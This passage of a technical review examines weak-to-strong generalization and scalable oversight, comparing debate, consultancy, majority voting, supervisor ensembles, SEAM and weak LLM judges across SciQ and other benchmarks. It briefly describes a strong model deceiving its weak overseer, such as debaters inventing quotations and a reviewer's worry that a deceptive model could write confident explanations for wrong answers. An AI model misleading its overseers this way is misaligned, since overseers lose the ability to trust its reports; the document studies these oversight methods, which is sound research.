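In the debate, two copies of Qwen-7B each write an explanation, one assuming the proposed answer is correct and the other assuming it is incorrect. In the second and third rounds, each copy reads the other's explanation and revises its own. The supervisor sees only the two latest explanations before giving its verdict. Its accuracy fell from 0.676 to 0.642 after one round, then rose to 0.667 after three.

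Sang and colleagues give an example of the failures. The question is what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer is "hydrogen". One copy argues for the answer on the grounds that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms. The other copy replies that organic chemistry studies organic compounds, which contain carbon. The supervisor accepts "hydrogen" after this debate, but without the debate it rejects the answer and explains that the field studies organic compounds.

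They offer two explanations. One is that debate suits subjective questions, while SciQ has objective answers. Later experiments are strong evidence against this. Lang and colleagues got better students on SciQ itself when they fine-tuned the supervisors to read debate transcripts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped several weak judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, where a computer can check the answer.

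The other explanation, which has more support, is that the helpers were too weak to follow debate instructions and the supervisor was too weak to handle a long, tangled context. In the experiments by Lang and colleagues, a single supervisor gained little from the transcripts, and debates of more than three turns lowered the student's score. The smallest judge that Elasky and colleagues tried, with 4 billion parameters, gained nothing from debate.

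But length can't be the problem in the hydrogen example, because the two arguments total only 70 words and the second contains the fact that settles the question. The supervisor also does well with notes. The problem is more likely that half of every debate defends the wrong side by design, whereas a note contains only the facts as the helper recalls them. A supervisor that can't tell which half is wrong may do better without the debate.

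Some details of the setup probably made this worse:

- The argument for accepting the answer always came first. Swapping the order on half the items would have shown whether the supervisor favored whichever side it read first.
- The instructions told each debater to treat the other's explanation as additional information for improving its own. They did not ask it to find flaws, as the instructions in Lang and colleagues' debates did.
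- The supervisor had to answer the debate prompt with a single word, while the ordinary prompt left it free to explain itself. This difference might matter on some questions. In the hydrogen example, though, the unaided supervisor gave its verdict first and its explanation afterwards, so the explanation can't have produced the verdict.

The partial recovery over three rounds may be a real effect of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), extra turns helped a judge that had to reply in fewer than fifty words without reasoning first, but made no difference to an ordinary judge. Sang and colleagues' supervisor was similarly restricted, but its third-round score was still no better than its score without help.

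### When a vote helps

Voting needs no helper. If there are two possible answers and each of $n$ votes (an odd number) is independently correct with probability $p$, the majority is correct with probability

$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

This is the formula behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions. When $p$ is above one half, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of votes grows. With $p = 0.7$ and 11 votes, it is about 92%.

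However, $p$ can differ from question to question. A supervisor that scores 70% on a test seldom has a 70% chance of answering every question correctly. Suppose it has a 90% chance on six questions out of ten and a 40% chance on the other four. The average is still 70%, but voting now raises its accuracy on the easy questions and lowers it on the hard ones.

| Number of votes | 70% chance on every question | 90% on six in ten, 40% on the rest |
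|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 83.7 | 72.2 |
| 11 | 92.2 | 69.8 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 60 |

With 11 votes, the supervisor is almost certain to get the easy questions right, but its chance of getting a hard one right drops from 40% to about 25%. These effects nearly cancel, so accuracy is 69.8%, slightly lower than with one vote.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out this case in general. If a share $\alpha$ of the questions has chance $p_1 > \frac12$ and the rest have chance $p_2 < \frac12$, accuracy after $n$ votes is $\alpha P_n(p_1) + (1-\alpha) P_n(p_2)$. When it rises and then falls, the best number of votes is, up to rounding,

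$$n^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}.$$

In the example this gives about 3.7, and three votes are in fact best. They saw the same rise and fall in practice when GPT-3.5 checked factual claims with up to 1,000 votes. On one claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time. With more than two options, a long enough vote picks the model's most frequent answer, so it will get this claim wrong every time.

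Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, put the same point in terms of correlation. Repeated answers from one model are independent once the question is fixed. Across a whole test they still look correlated, because some questions are easier than others:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)},$$

where $p_k$ is the chance of a correct answer on question $k$ and $\bar p$ is the average chance. As a measure of how far they reduce random variation, $N$ votes are worth only $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. In the example $\rho$ is about 0.29, so 11 votes are worth fewer than three.

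Real models were more repetitive than that. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, and $\rho$ averaged 0.78 when the models answered first and explained afterwards. At that level, 30 votes are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. On ARC-Challenge, a science question set fairly similar to SciQ, going from 2 votes to 30 raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Sampling with more randomness did not help in the one model they checked, because it only added variety among the wrong answers.

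Two of the 13 models reasoned before answering regardless of the prompt, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from 30 votes. None of the others gained more than a point, probably because a new chain of thought can lead to a different answer, while a model that answers immediately tends to repeat itself. If so, reasoning time and voting help more together than their separate gains suggest, and a weak-to-strong experiment that tests voting with a supervisor that answers immediately will underestimate how much voting helps.

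### Eleven runs of the same supervisor

Sang and colleagues combined voting with notes by running the whole procedure 11 times, apparently with new notes each time, and taking the majority verdict. Label accuracy rose from 0.749 to 0.768. If the runs' errors had been independent, it would have reached about 0.965, so nearly all of the supervisor's errors must have recurred from run to run. Accuracy levelled off near 0.77 as votes were added. If that is the limit, the supervisor usually gives the wrong verdict on about 23% of the items, and more votes won't correct those errors.

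Adding voting to the notes raised the student's score by 0.3 points, or six test items. Li and Cai's analysis gives a reason to expect a small gain, since the student tends to average out the errors that a vote removes. The notes added 7.3 points to the labels and 2.2 to the student. A larger share of the label gain carried over to the student than with voting, which fits the idea that missing facts cause repeated errors. However, the student's gain from voting is too small to test the prediction. There is also no student whose supervisor voted without notes, so the effect of voting alone is unclear.

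They also tried to get three voters out of a single run by reading answers from the supervisor's last three layers. The last layer alone scored 0.749, and the two before it scored 0.683 and 0.690. A majority vote of the three scored 0.717, worse than the last layer alone. Three independent voters with those scores would have reached 0.79.

They suggest that future work use voters of similar size but different architecture. This should reduce the overlap between errors, though probably less than one would hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843 on legal questions, while the best single model scored 0.905. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Fortuna and Bertalanič's best mixed team of five models beat its average member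 by 22 points but also fell short of its strongest member. An overseer who knows which labeler is best may do better by relying on that one.

### Better GPT-2 labels and their students

Sang and colleagues' other experiments use older, smaller models and follow the standard setup more closely. The supervisors are GPT-2 classifiers fine-tuned on correct SciQ labels, and the aid is a group of classifiers in place of one, which is more like using a panel of raters than giving one rater more time.

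They built the groups in two main ways. The first was bootstrap sampling, where each member trains on its own random draw from the training data, with some items repeated and others left out. They trained 17 copies of GPT-2-small and 7 of GPT-2-medium this way. The second was to train a classifier on each of 13 layers of GPT-2-medium. Groups generally beat a single model once they had more than five members, and the gains leveled off after about ten.

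| Supervisor | Labels | GPT-2-medium student | GPT-2-large student | GPT-2-XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2-small | 0.661 | 0.659 | 0.676 | 0.682 |
| 17 GPT-2-small, bootstrap | 0.689 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.682 |
| One GPT-2-medium | 0.694 | – | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| 7 GPT-2-medium, bootstrap | 0.714 | – | 0.727 | 0.738 |
| 13 layers of GPT-2-medium | 0.719 | – | 0.721 | 0.731 |

Combining layers gave the most accurate labels, 0.719 against 0.714 for bootstrap sampling, but the GPT-2-XL student scored higher with the bootstrap labels, 0.738 against 0.731. Sang and colleagues think that bootstrap sampling keeps more diversity among the supervisors. Another possibility, in Li and Cai's terms, is that classifiers built on one network repeat that network's characteristic mistakes, which a larger GPT-2 can easily learn. Nobody has tested this second explanation on the two sets of labels,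 and the evidence for either is thin, since the 0.7-point gap between the students is 14 test items.

With GPT-2-small supervisors, bootstrap sampling improved the labels by 2.8 points. The medium student gained 1.9 points, the large student 1.2 and the XL student nothing. None of the three beat the group of labelers that taught it, so the better labels eliminated any earlier weak-to-strong generalization. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), a later method for combining weak labelers, the group also scored about as well as a strong student trained in the usual way, but students trained on the group's labels still gained 2 to 3 points on three question sets.

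Boosting, in which each new classifier concentrates on the items that earlier ones got wrong, did worse. One variant, AdaBoost, barely changed the label score (0.685 to 0.686) and lowered the XL student's score from 0.685 to 0.676. The other, gradient boosting, raised the label score to 0.695, but the XL student's score still fell to 0.679. The later classifiers were weak, with AdaBoost's third scoring 0.52, barely above guessing.

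All of these numbers warrant some caution because the baseline differs between the two sets of experiments. A single GPT-2-small supervisor scores 0.661 in the bootstrap sampling experiments and 0.685 in the boosting experiments, though the setups should be nearly the same. This 2.4-point gap is almost as large as the 2.8 points credited to bootstrap sampling. Ranking the methods would take several training runs per condition.

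### Votes in very small models

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how voting changes individual answers in models even smaller than Qwen-1.8B. They tested Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at 16-bit precision and compressed to 4 bits. Each model attempted the first 200 problems of GSM8K and of MATH-500, a subset of MATH, reasoning step by step. For each problem, it gave one greedy answer, always choosing the most likely next token, and five randomly sampled answers. The most frequent of the five was the vote.

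| Model | Test | Greedy | Vote of five | Vote corrects | Vote spoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemma, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5 | 44.5 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0 | 19.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
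| Gemma, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The last two columns give the percentage of problems on which the greedy answer was wrong and the vote right, and the reverse. The difference between them is the net gain. Voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight cases. In the other case it lowered accuracy by 3 points, but that was a single run in which voting corrected 8 wrong answers and made 14 right ones wrong, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The title's claim that voting hurts is therefore best read as being about individual answers, since voting turned at least 3% of them from right to wrong in every row.

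The first row is the most interesting for weak labels because 22.5% of the problems switched between right and wrong, though accuracy changed by only 1.5 points overall. The two sets of labels would therefore have almost the same accuracy but quite different mistakes. Yang and colleagues trained no students, so we don't know which set would teach better.

Across the models, 80 to 90% of the spoiled answers lost to an answer with two votes or fewer. In 42 to 67% of these losses, depending on the model, the right answer was among the five samples but didn't win. The 16-bit Qwen produced an average of 3.8 different answers in five samples, and on 72% of the problems no answer got more than two votes. Part of the damage may come from the sampling rather than the vote, since a small model's random samples are probably worse on average than its greedy answer. The study does not report the accuracy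 of single samples, which would separate the two effects.

Yang and colleagues address this by predicting from the greedy answer whether a vote is worth holding. For three of the four models, the best predictor was a simple classifier using the model's confidence and the problem's length and layout. Confidence alone was best for the fourth. Depending on the model, these predictors skipped 45 to 99% of the votes and kept about 98% of the accuracy of voting on every problem. The accuracy figure is uncertain, and the lower bounds of its intervals range from 76% to 86%. The results cover only five-answer votes on mathematics problems, and larger votes or models trained to reason could behave differently.

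An experimenter producing weak labels can also leave out items where the vote is close. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, do something similar with labels for the steps of biological arguments. They take the majority label from several weak labelers, then choose which labels the student trains on partly by how much the labelers agree on that step and on similar ones. They report competitive results with fewer labels. With a supervisor as small as Qwen-2.5-0.5B, though, requiring three votes out of five would discard 72% of the problems. The remaining problems would mostly be easy, and Shi and colleagues' MATH student scored below its supervisor after similar filtering.

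## A small labeler trained to read debates

Sang and colleagues' 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor had no training in using debates, and debates made its labels slightly worse. Lang and colleagues trained their supervisor to use debates by fine-tuning Qwen-7B on questions with a debate attached, so it could learn from the correct answers which arguments to trust. Qwen-14B supplied the debates and was also the student.

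### From debate to weak label

The task is again to decide whether a proposed answer is correct.

1. The researchers assign opposite sides at random to two copies of Qwen-14B. The first argues for its side, the second argues back and lists flaws in the first argument, and the first replies.
2. They attach the transcript to the question and fine-tune Qwen-7B, as a two-output classifier, on the correct labels for half of the data.
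3. They repeat both steps with new random seeds until they have four supervisors, each trained on its own set of debates.
4. The four supervisors read debates about the other half of the data. The average of their predictions is the weak label, and another copy of Qwen-14B trains on it.

The aided and unaided supervisors are the same kind of classifier, so this aid doesn't require changing the output format. Besides SciQ, the datasets are BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CosmosQA (questions about everyday situations) and Anthropic-HH (human preferences between chatbot replies).

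| Dataset | Unaided supervisor | Student, unaided labels | Student, debate labels | Ceiling | PGR, unaided labels | PGR, debate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 44.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 51.3% | 69.2% |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 30.4% | 56.5% |
| Anthropic-HH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 35.0% | 70.0% |

The PGR gains look large because the supervisor is only 2 to 4 points below the ceiling. The students' accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points. On SciQ that is about 22 test items, again assuming a test set of 2,000. Lang and colleagues report no error bars, but accuracy improved on all three question-answering datasets, and the extra training terms they tried, which reward the student's confidence, never added more than 0.2 points.

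The doubling on Anthropic-HH means very little because it corresponds to a rise from 49.5 to 50.2 on a task where guessing scores about 50. The supervisor scores below that, and even the model trained on correct labels scores barely above it. With 5,000 test items, each of these scores would have a standard error of 0.7 points, as large as the gain.

Both PGR columns use the unaided supervisor as the baseline, and the paper doesn't report how accurate the aided supervisors were. If their averaged labels scored about 92.0 on SciQ, PGR measured from the aided baseline would be 44%, the same as without debates. If the labels scored 92.6, PGR would be zero, because the student would be no more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

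### Why four debates work better than one

Lang and colleagues looked for the source of the gain by training students on labels from several other kinds of supervisor. The scores are the students' accuracies.

| Help for the supervisor | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| One debate, one model | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| One debate, four models | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
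| Four debates, four models | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Consultancy | 91.5 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| Market-making | 91.6 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 49.5 |

A single supervisor that reads one debate per question hardly helps the student. Averaging four supervisors that read the same debate and differ only in fine-tuning seed adds at most another 0.2 points. Most of the improvement appears only when each supervisor reads a different debate.

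A simple model explains why. Suppose a supervisor's squared error has three independent parts: $S$ recurs whatever debate it reads, $D$ depends on the particular debate, and $F$ comes from chance in fine-tuning. Averaging four supervisors then leaves

$$\text{one shared debate: } S + D + \tfrac{F}{4}, \qquad \text{four debates: } S + \tfrac{D}{4} + \tfrac{F}{4}.$$

If a debater invents a fact and its opponent misses it, all four supervisors in the first group read the same false claim. In a fresh debate, the claim may not come up, or the opponent may catch it. The small gain from varying only the fine-tuning seed suggests that $F$ was small. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports a similar pattern for reward models. Groups whose members were pretrained separately were more diverse and generalized better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning.

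Li and Cai give a condition for when an extra supervisor is useful to a linear student. Let $a$ be the part of the current group's error that the student inherits, and $b$ the same part of the new supervisor's error. If the group is weighted as well as possible, the new supervisor helps exactly when

$$\langle a, b \rangle < \|a\|^2.$$

A supervisor that repeats the group's error has $b = a$ and adds nothing. Li and Cai also show that disagreement between supervisors reveals how their errors differ, but not the error they share. So if Qwen-14B makes the same false assumption in all four debates, the supervisors may agree on a wrong label, and their predictions would not show that it is wrong.

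On the two datasets where Lang and colleagues varied the number of supervisors, the student improved markedly between three and four supervisors and then levelled off. This fits the model badly, because averaging should help most at the start. The second supervisor should remove half of the error that averaging can remove, and the fourth only a twelfth. The jump may therefore be partly chance, in which case the scores with four supervisors are somewhat too high.

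The other forms of assistance helped little. In consultancy, one copy of Qwen-14B argues for a randomly chosen answer, so it defends the wrong one half the time. In market-making, it argues against whichever answer the unaided supervisor picked. Since that supervisor is right on 90% of SciQ items, a supervisor reading these arguments could score about 90% just by rejecting the answer they support. Both methods also use one turn of argument instead of three. The paper doesn't specify whether either used four supervisors with different texts. If they used only one, the fair comparison is with the single supervisor that read one debate, which leads them by at most 0.6 points.

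### The student's own knowledge in the labels

The debaters and the student start from the same weights, so all the new information in the aided labels comes from the model that later trains on them. The supervisor contributes by choosing between the arguments, using what it learned from correct labels. How much of the student's gain depends on that choice?

Debate makes it harder for the supervisor to copy the strong model, because the transcript defends both answers. But Qwen-14B probably argues better for the answer it would have given anyway, and a supervisor trained on thousands of examples could learn to recognize the difference. Its labels would then mostly match Qwen-14B's own answers, and four debates would work much like a vote over four samples from Qwen-14B. In the ablations, extra supervisors added little and extra debates added most of the gain, which fits this explanation.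 It also fits the more favorable explanation that a supervisor judges better after seeing more arguments.

Recovering the strong model's knowledge is not a fault in itself. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, describes the goal as drawing out a strong model's abilities as if it had been trained on correct answers.

Besides passing on the strong model's errors, the supervisor might fail to teach what it could have taught independently. Goel and colleagues found that training on correct labels raised their students' accuracy by 11.2 points on average. They estimated a possible gain of 14.1 points if a student also got right everything its weak supervisor did. If the supervisor mostly follows the student's arguments, the student could miss some of that extra 2.9 points.

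Two controls would help to separate better supervision from returning knowledge:

- **Labels from Qwen-14B alone.** It would answer each training question several times, with no help from Qwen-7B, and a student would train on the averaged answers. If this student also reached 92.6 on SciQ, the supervisor would have contributed nothing measurable.
- **Debaters from another model family**, of similar ability, with the student unchanged. The informative items are those on which the new debaters and the untrained student disagree. If the supervisor's labels move the student towards the right answer on these, they carry knowledge that it did not supply.

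An experiment also needs four supervisors without debates, to measure the effect of averaging alone.

Other work on students that learn from their own labels gives mixed evidence. EleutherAI used trained students to relabel their own training data, then trained fresh copies on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. Lang and colleagues' later selective method used Qwen-14B's own answers wherever a classifier predicted that the model knew the answer, and labels from an unaided 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor elsewhere. PGR on SciQ rose from 44.8% to 70.8%, nearly as much as with debates.

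The student's own answers may not have caused most of the rise, because the classifier needed extra training on correct answers from another science dataset, and a student that got this training but kept all the weak labels already reached 64.4%. Selecting labels mattered more on CosmosQA, where PGR rose from 21.2% with ordinary training to 29.7% with the extra training and 44.6% with the full method.

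### When the strong model writes the reasoning

*Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) ran the first of these controls in a different setting. In its method, SEAM, a strong model writes reasoning that helps a weak one choose the better of two chatbot replies. The weak supervisor, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, was already trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably, while the strong model, Qwen2-7B, was only pretrained.

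The reasoning takes the form of a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of checks that psychologists use to describe quick decisions. The researchers wrote 11 principles, such as "Objective" and "Privacy Protection". For each pair of replies, the strong model picks the principle it considers most relevant and explains how the replies compare on it. Then it adds a second principle, and so on. After each step, a program scores the explanation as

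$$i = 1 - H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, in bits, of the strong model's preference between the replies. If the strong model is split 50–50, the score is 0. If it favors one reply by 90 to 10, the score is 0.53. When a new principle lowers the score, the program drops it and tries another, and a second failure at the same level ends the search.

In one example, a user asks how to find drug dealers on Facebook. The tree covers obeying the law, being engaging and protecting privacy, and its explanation favors the reply that refuses. The weak model reads the explanation and chooses a reply. According to the paper's abstract, the weak model also picks which steps of the tree to use, but in the method a fixed rule selects the last step that raised the score, and the weak model decides only which reply is better.

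A final filter discards the lower-scoring half of the items. The table gives the accuracy of students trained on each set of labels. Two datasets concern helpfulness (AHelpful and HelpSteer), two concern harmlessness (AHarmless and CaiHarmless), and two combine both.

| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Unaided labels | Strong model's own labels | SEAM, no filter | SEAM | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
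| AHelpful | 61.1 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| HelpSteer | 62.6 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| AHarmless | 44.5 | 38.7 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 64.1 |
| CaiHarmless | 53.6 | 52.4 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 52.3 | 91.9 |
| AnthropicHH | 51.1 | 53.3 | 55.9 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 55.5 |
| SafeRLHF | 54.2 | 49.7 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 54.6 | 50.3 |
| Average | 54.5 | 56.0 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 67.8 |

Average PGR was 11% with unaided labels, 29% with the strong model's own labels and 42% with SEAM. PGR for individual datasets is less useful, because some students scored above the ceiling on three of them, and on SafeRLHF the ceiling is below the weak supervisor's score.

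The results include a column for the strong model's own labels, a control that the debate experiment lacked. Without the filter, SEAM raised the student's average by 3.4 points over unaided labels. The strong model's own labels raised it by 2.3 points, about two thirds as much, without any weak supervisor. On the two helpfulness datasets, they did slightly better than unfiltered SEAM.

SEAM's clearest lead over these labels is on AHarmless, where it is 4.8 points ahead without the filter. Both students score below 50% in that comparison, so they prefer the more harmful reply more often than not. SEAM weakened that preference, and the full method brought the student to chance.

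Even this lead may not come from the weak model. In the control, the strong model chose a reply immediately, while SEAM's labels followed several steps of written reasoning. The experiment also needed a control in which the strong model labeled the items after reading its own explanations. When Li and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with Llama 3 8B on three of the datasets, SEAM's average lead over the strong model's own labels fell from 3.1 points to 0.4.

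A further experiment favors SEAM more strongly. Li and colleagues used the students' preferences to train chatbots, and GPT-4o compared each chatbot's replies with those of the same model before this training. The trained chatbot's win rate was 70.0% with unfiltered SEAM, 42.2% with the strong model's own labels and 72.7% with the ceiling model. GPT-4o's instructions listed the same 11 principles, which could favor SEAM, although the prompts for the other methods listed them too. This experiment lacks the same control, so it is clearer evidence for written reasoning than for the weak model's judgment.

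On CaiHarmless, the filter raised label accuracy from 56.9% to 68.2%, but the student's score fell from 54.4 to 52.3. The ceiling was 91.9. The two label accuracies cover different items, because the filter keeps only those on which the strong model's explanations made the labeler most confident.

In this experiment, debate lowered average label accuracy from 54.6% to 50.5% and the student's accuracy from 56.0% to 52.8%. Like Sang and colleagues' supervisor, the supervisor here was small and had not been trained to read debates. The supervisors that benefited from debate had that training, but they were also more than four times as large, so either difference could explain the result.

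In their reply to peer reviewers, Li and colleagues also compared SEAM with ordinary chain of thought written by the strong model. SEAM's labels were 66.3% accurate, compared with 57.2% for the best chain-of-thought labels. But the chain-of-thought labels apparently did not go through the filter, and SEAM's lead falls from 9.1 points to 3.5 when its labels skip the filter too.

One reviewer raised their review score after seeing this comparison but still objected that SEAM assumes an honest strong model, since the prompts always ask it to apply the right principles. A deceptive model could write a confident explanation for the wrong reply, and SEAM's score would reward that confidence. The reviewer suggested using the trees in consultancy, where the strong model must defend a randomly chosen side, or in debate, where a second copy could criticize the explanation.

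## A weak judge given the source text or room to reason

In the debate and SEAM experiments, everything extra that the supervisor read before labeling came from the strong model. A person checking an answer can also go back to the source or take longer over it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave weak judges the source text, arguments from a stronger model, or room to write out their own reasoning, and measured how often the judges picked the right answer. They trained no students, so their results measure the quality of the labels, not what a strong model would learn from them.

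### Nine tasks and four judges

Every question has two possible answers, one of them correct, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks.

| Task | What the judge decides | Is there an article? |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long stories, mostly science fiction | Yes |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages | Yes |
| GPQA-extractive | Graduate-level science questions | Yes, an expert's explanation of the answer |
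| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | No |
| MMLU | School and college questions in many subjects | No |
| GSM8KQA | Which of two programs solves a word problem | No |
| PrOntoQA | Which of two chains of logical steps is valid | No |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | No |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | No |

The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Gemma was the weakest and Pro 1.5 the strongest. Pro 1.5 also wrote the arguments in the main experiments, so when it was the judge, the arguments came from a model no stronger than itself. It was the only judge that could read images.

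The judges answered under four conditions:

- *Alone*: the judge sees only the question and the two answers.
- *With the article*: the judge reads the whole article first. This applies only to the three reading tasks.
- *Consultancy*: one copy of Pro 1.5 argues for an answer over three rounds, and the judge asks it questions. The researchers ran each question twice, with the consultant defending the correct answer once and the wrong answer once.
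- *Debate*: two copies of Pro 1.5 argue for opposite answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words a turn. For each turn, Pro 1.5 writes four drafts and picks the most persuasive.

On the reading tasks, consultants and debaters always have the article, but the judge in consultancy and debate doesn't and has to rely on what they quote from it.

### When the answer is in a text

On the reading tasks, all four judges did best when they read the article themselves. Debate was better than consultancy or answering alone for every judge except Gemma 7B, which did no better with a debate than alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model should get information directly rather than through an oversight procedure. This makes sense, because a debate shows the judge only a few passages from the article, and one debater picks its passages to support the wrong answer.

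A judge that can't see the article can't tell whether a debater has invented a quotation, so the researchers added a checking tool. Debaters mark each passage they quote. A program searches the article for an exact match and labels the passage verified or unverified before the judge reads it. The researchers instruct the judge not to trust unverified passages.

The tool checks only the wording of quotations. One BoolQ question asks whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. According to the article, the cystic duct joins another duct to form the common bile duct. The debater defending "yes" quoted this sentence with some words left out and argued that the cystic duct must therefore be part of the common bile duct. The tool marked the quotation as unverified, apparently because of the omission. It would have verified the full sentence, even though that sentence doesn't support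 the debater's conclusion.

Even so, the tool may account for much of the benefit of debate on these tasks. Khan and colleagues had earlier run similar debates on QuALITY alone, and Kenton and colleagues think those results suggest that the verified quotations helped judges more than the arguments around them did. If so, the debates worked mainly as a slow form of retrieval. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that people overseeing very capable AI systems will have such a convenient way to check the systems' claims.

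The two versions of GPQA show why an article helps a judge so much. A judge without the explanation has to solve a science problem that is hard even for experts in neighboring fields, while a judge with it only has to recognize which answer the expert's written reasoning supports. Logic puzzles and word problems have no such text. The question already contains every fact the judge needs, and the difficulty is working out what follows from those facts.

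Kenton and colleagues did not give judges reference material on the tasks without an article, so they did not test whether it would help there. Some MMLU and TruthfulQA questions are about plain facts, and a judge that could search for its own sources might do better on them.

In a weak-to-strong experiment with this aid, the student would also need to see the articles. The answer to a question about one story doesn't help with the next, so a student trained on the aided labels without the articles could only memorize answers.

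### When there is nothing to look up

Kenton and colleagues present their accuracies in charts, so the table gives the direction of each difference, with p-values where they appear in the text. The last column pools the five text tasks that have no article, including the mathematics, logic and science questions.

| Judge | Reading tasks: debate compared with no article | Tasks without an article: debate compared with answering alone |
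|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5's result is the only significant gain in the last column, and it is weak evidence because, with four judges, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one comparison reaches the 5% level by luck. On the image questions, debate and answering alone did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

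Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed it would score 50%. Elasky and colleagues make the same criticism of consultancy in which the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse.

The judges' mistakes on logic problems suggest poor reasoning rather than missing information. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 PrOntoQA debates that Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use it. The causes were more varied on TruthfulQA, where six of 12 errors came from ambiguous questions and only one was impossible to avoid without outside information.

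The judge was no more accurate after three rounds of debate than after one, and using the most persuasive of four drafts was no better than using a single draft. Showing the judge six solved examples did not consistently help, and on three tasks the longer prompt left Gemma 7B unable to give a valid answer. Stronger debaters raised accuracy somewhat, but mainly on the reading tasks, where the judge depends on them for facts.

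Kenton and colleagues also tested having the strong model argue for the answer it would have chosen, which is closer to how people would use an AI assistant. On the text tasks without an article, Pro 1.5 chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge that always agreed with it would produce labels that are 84% correct, but every wrong label would repeat one of the strong model's mistakes. Judges in consultancy came close to always agreeing, because they were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. When the debate included an opponent, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones, which may be a good tradeoff for training a student.

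### Reasoning that didn't help in 2024

By default, the judges in these experiments gave only an answer. In a separate comparison, the researchers prompted them to explain their reasoning first. To the researchers' surprise, this either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. They suggest that a weak judge that writes its own reasoning may ignore the debaters' better reasoning.

That explanation could be right, but there are others. The prompt asked judges to consider the strengths and weaknesses of the arguments or answers, but it did not ask them to solve the problem, which logic and mathematics questions require. The samples were also fairly small. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for a score on 128 questions and nearly 2 points for a score on the five pooled text tasks, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

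The age of the judge models probably matters most. Kenton and colleagues published their results in July 2024, shortly before developers began releasing models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Their judges could write an explanation when asked, but had not been trained this way to use it to find and correct mistakes.

### The same judge with thinking on and off

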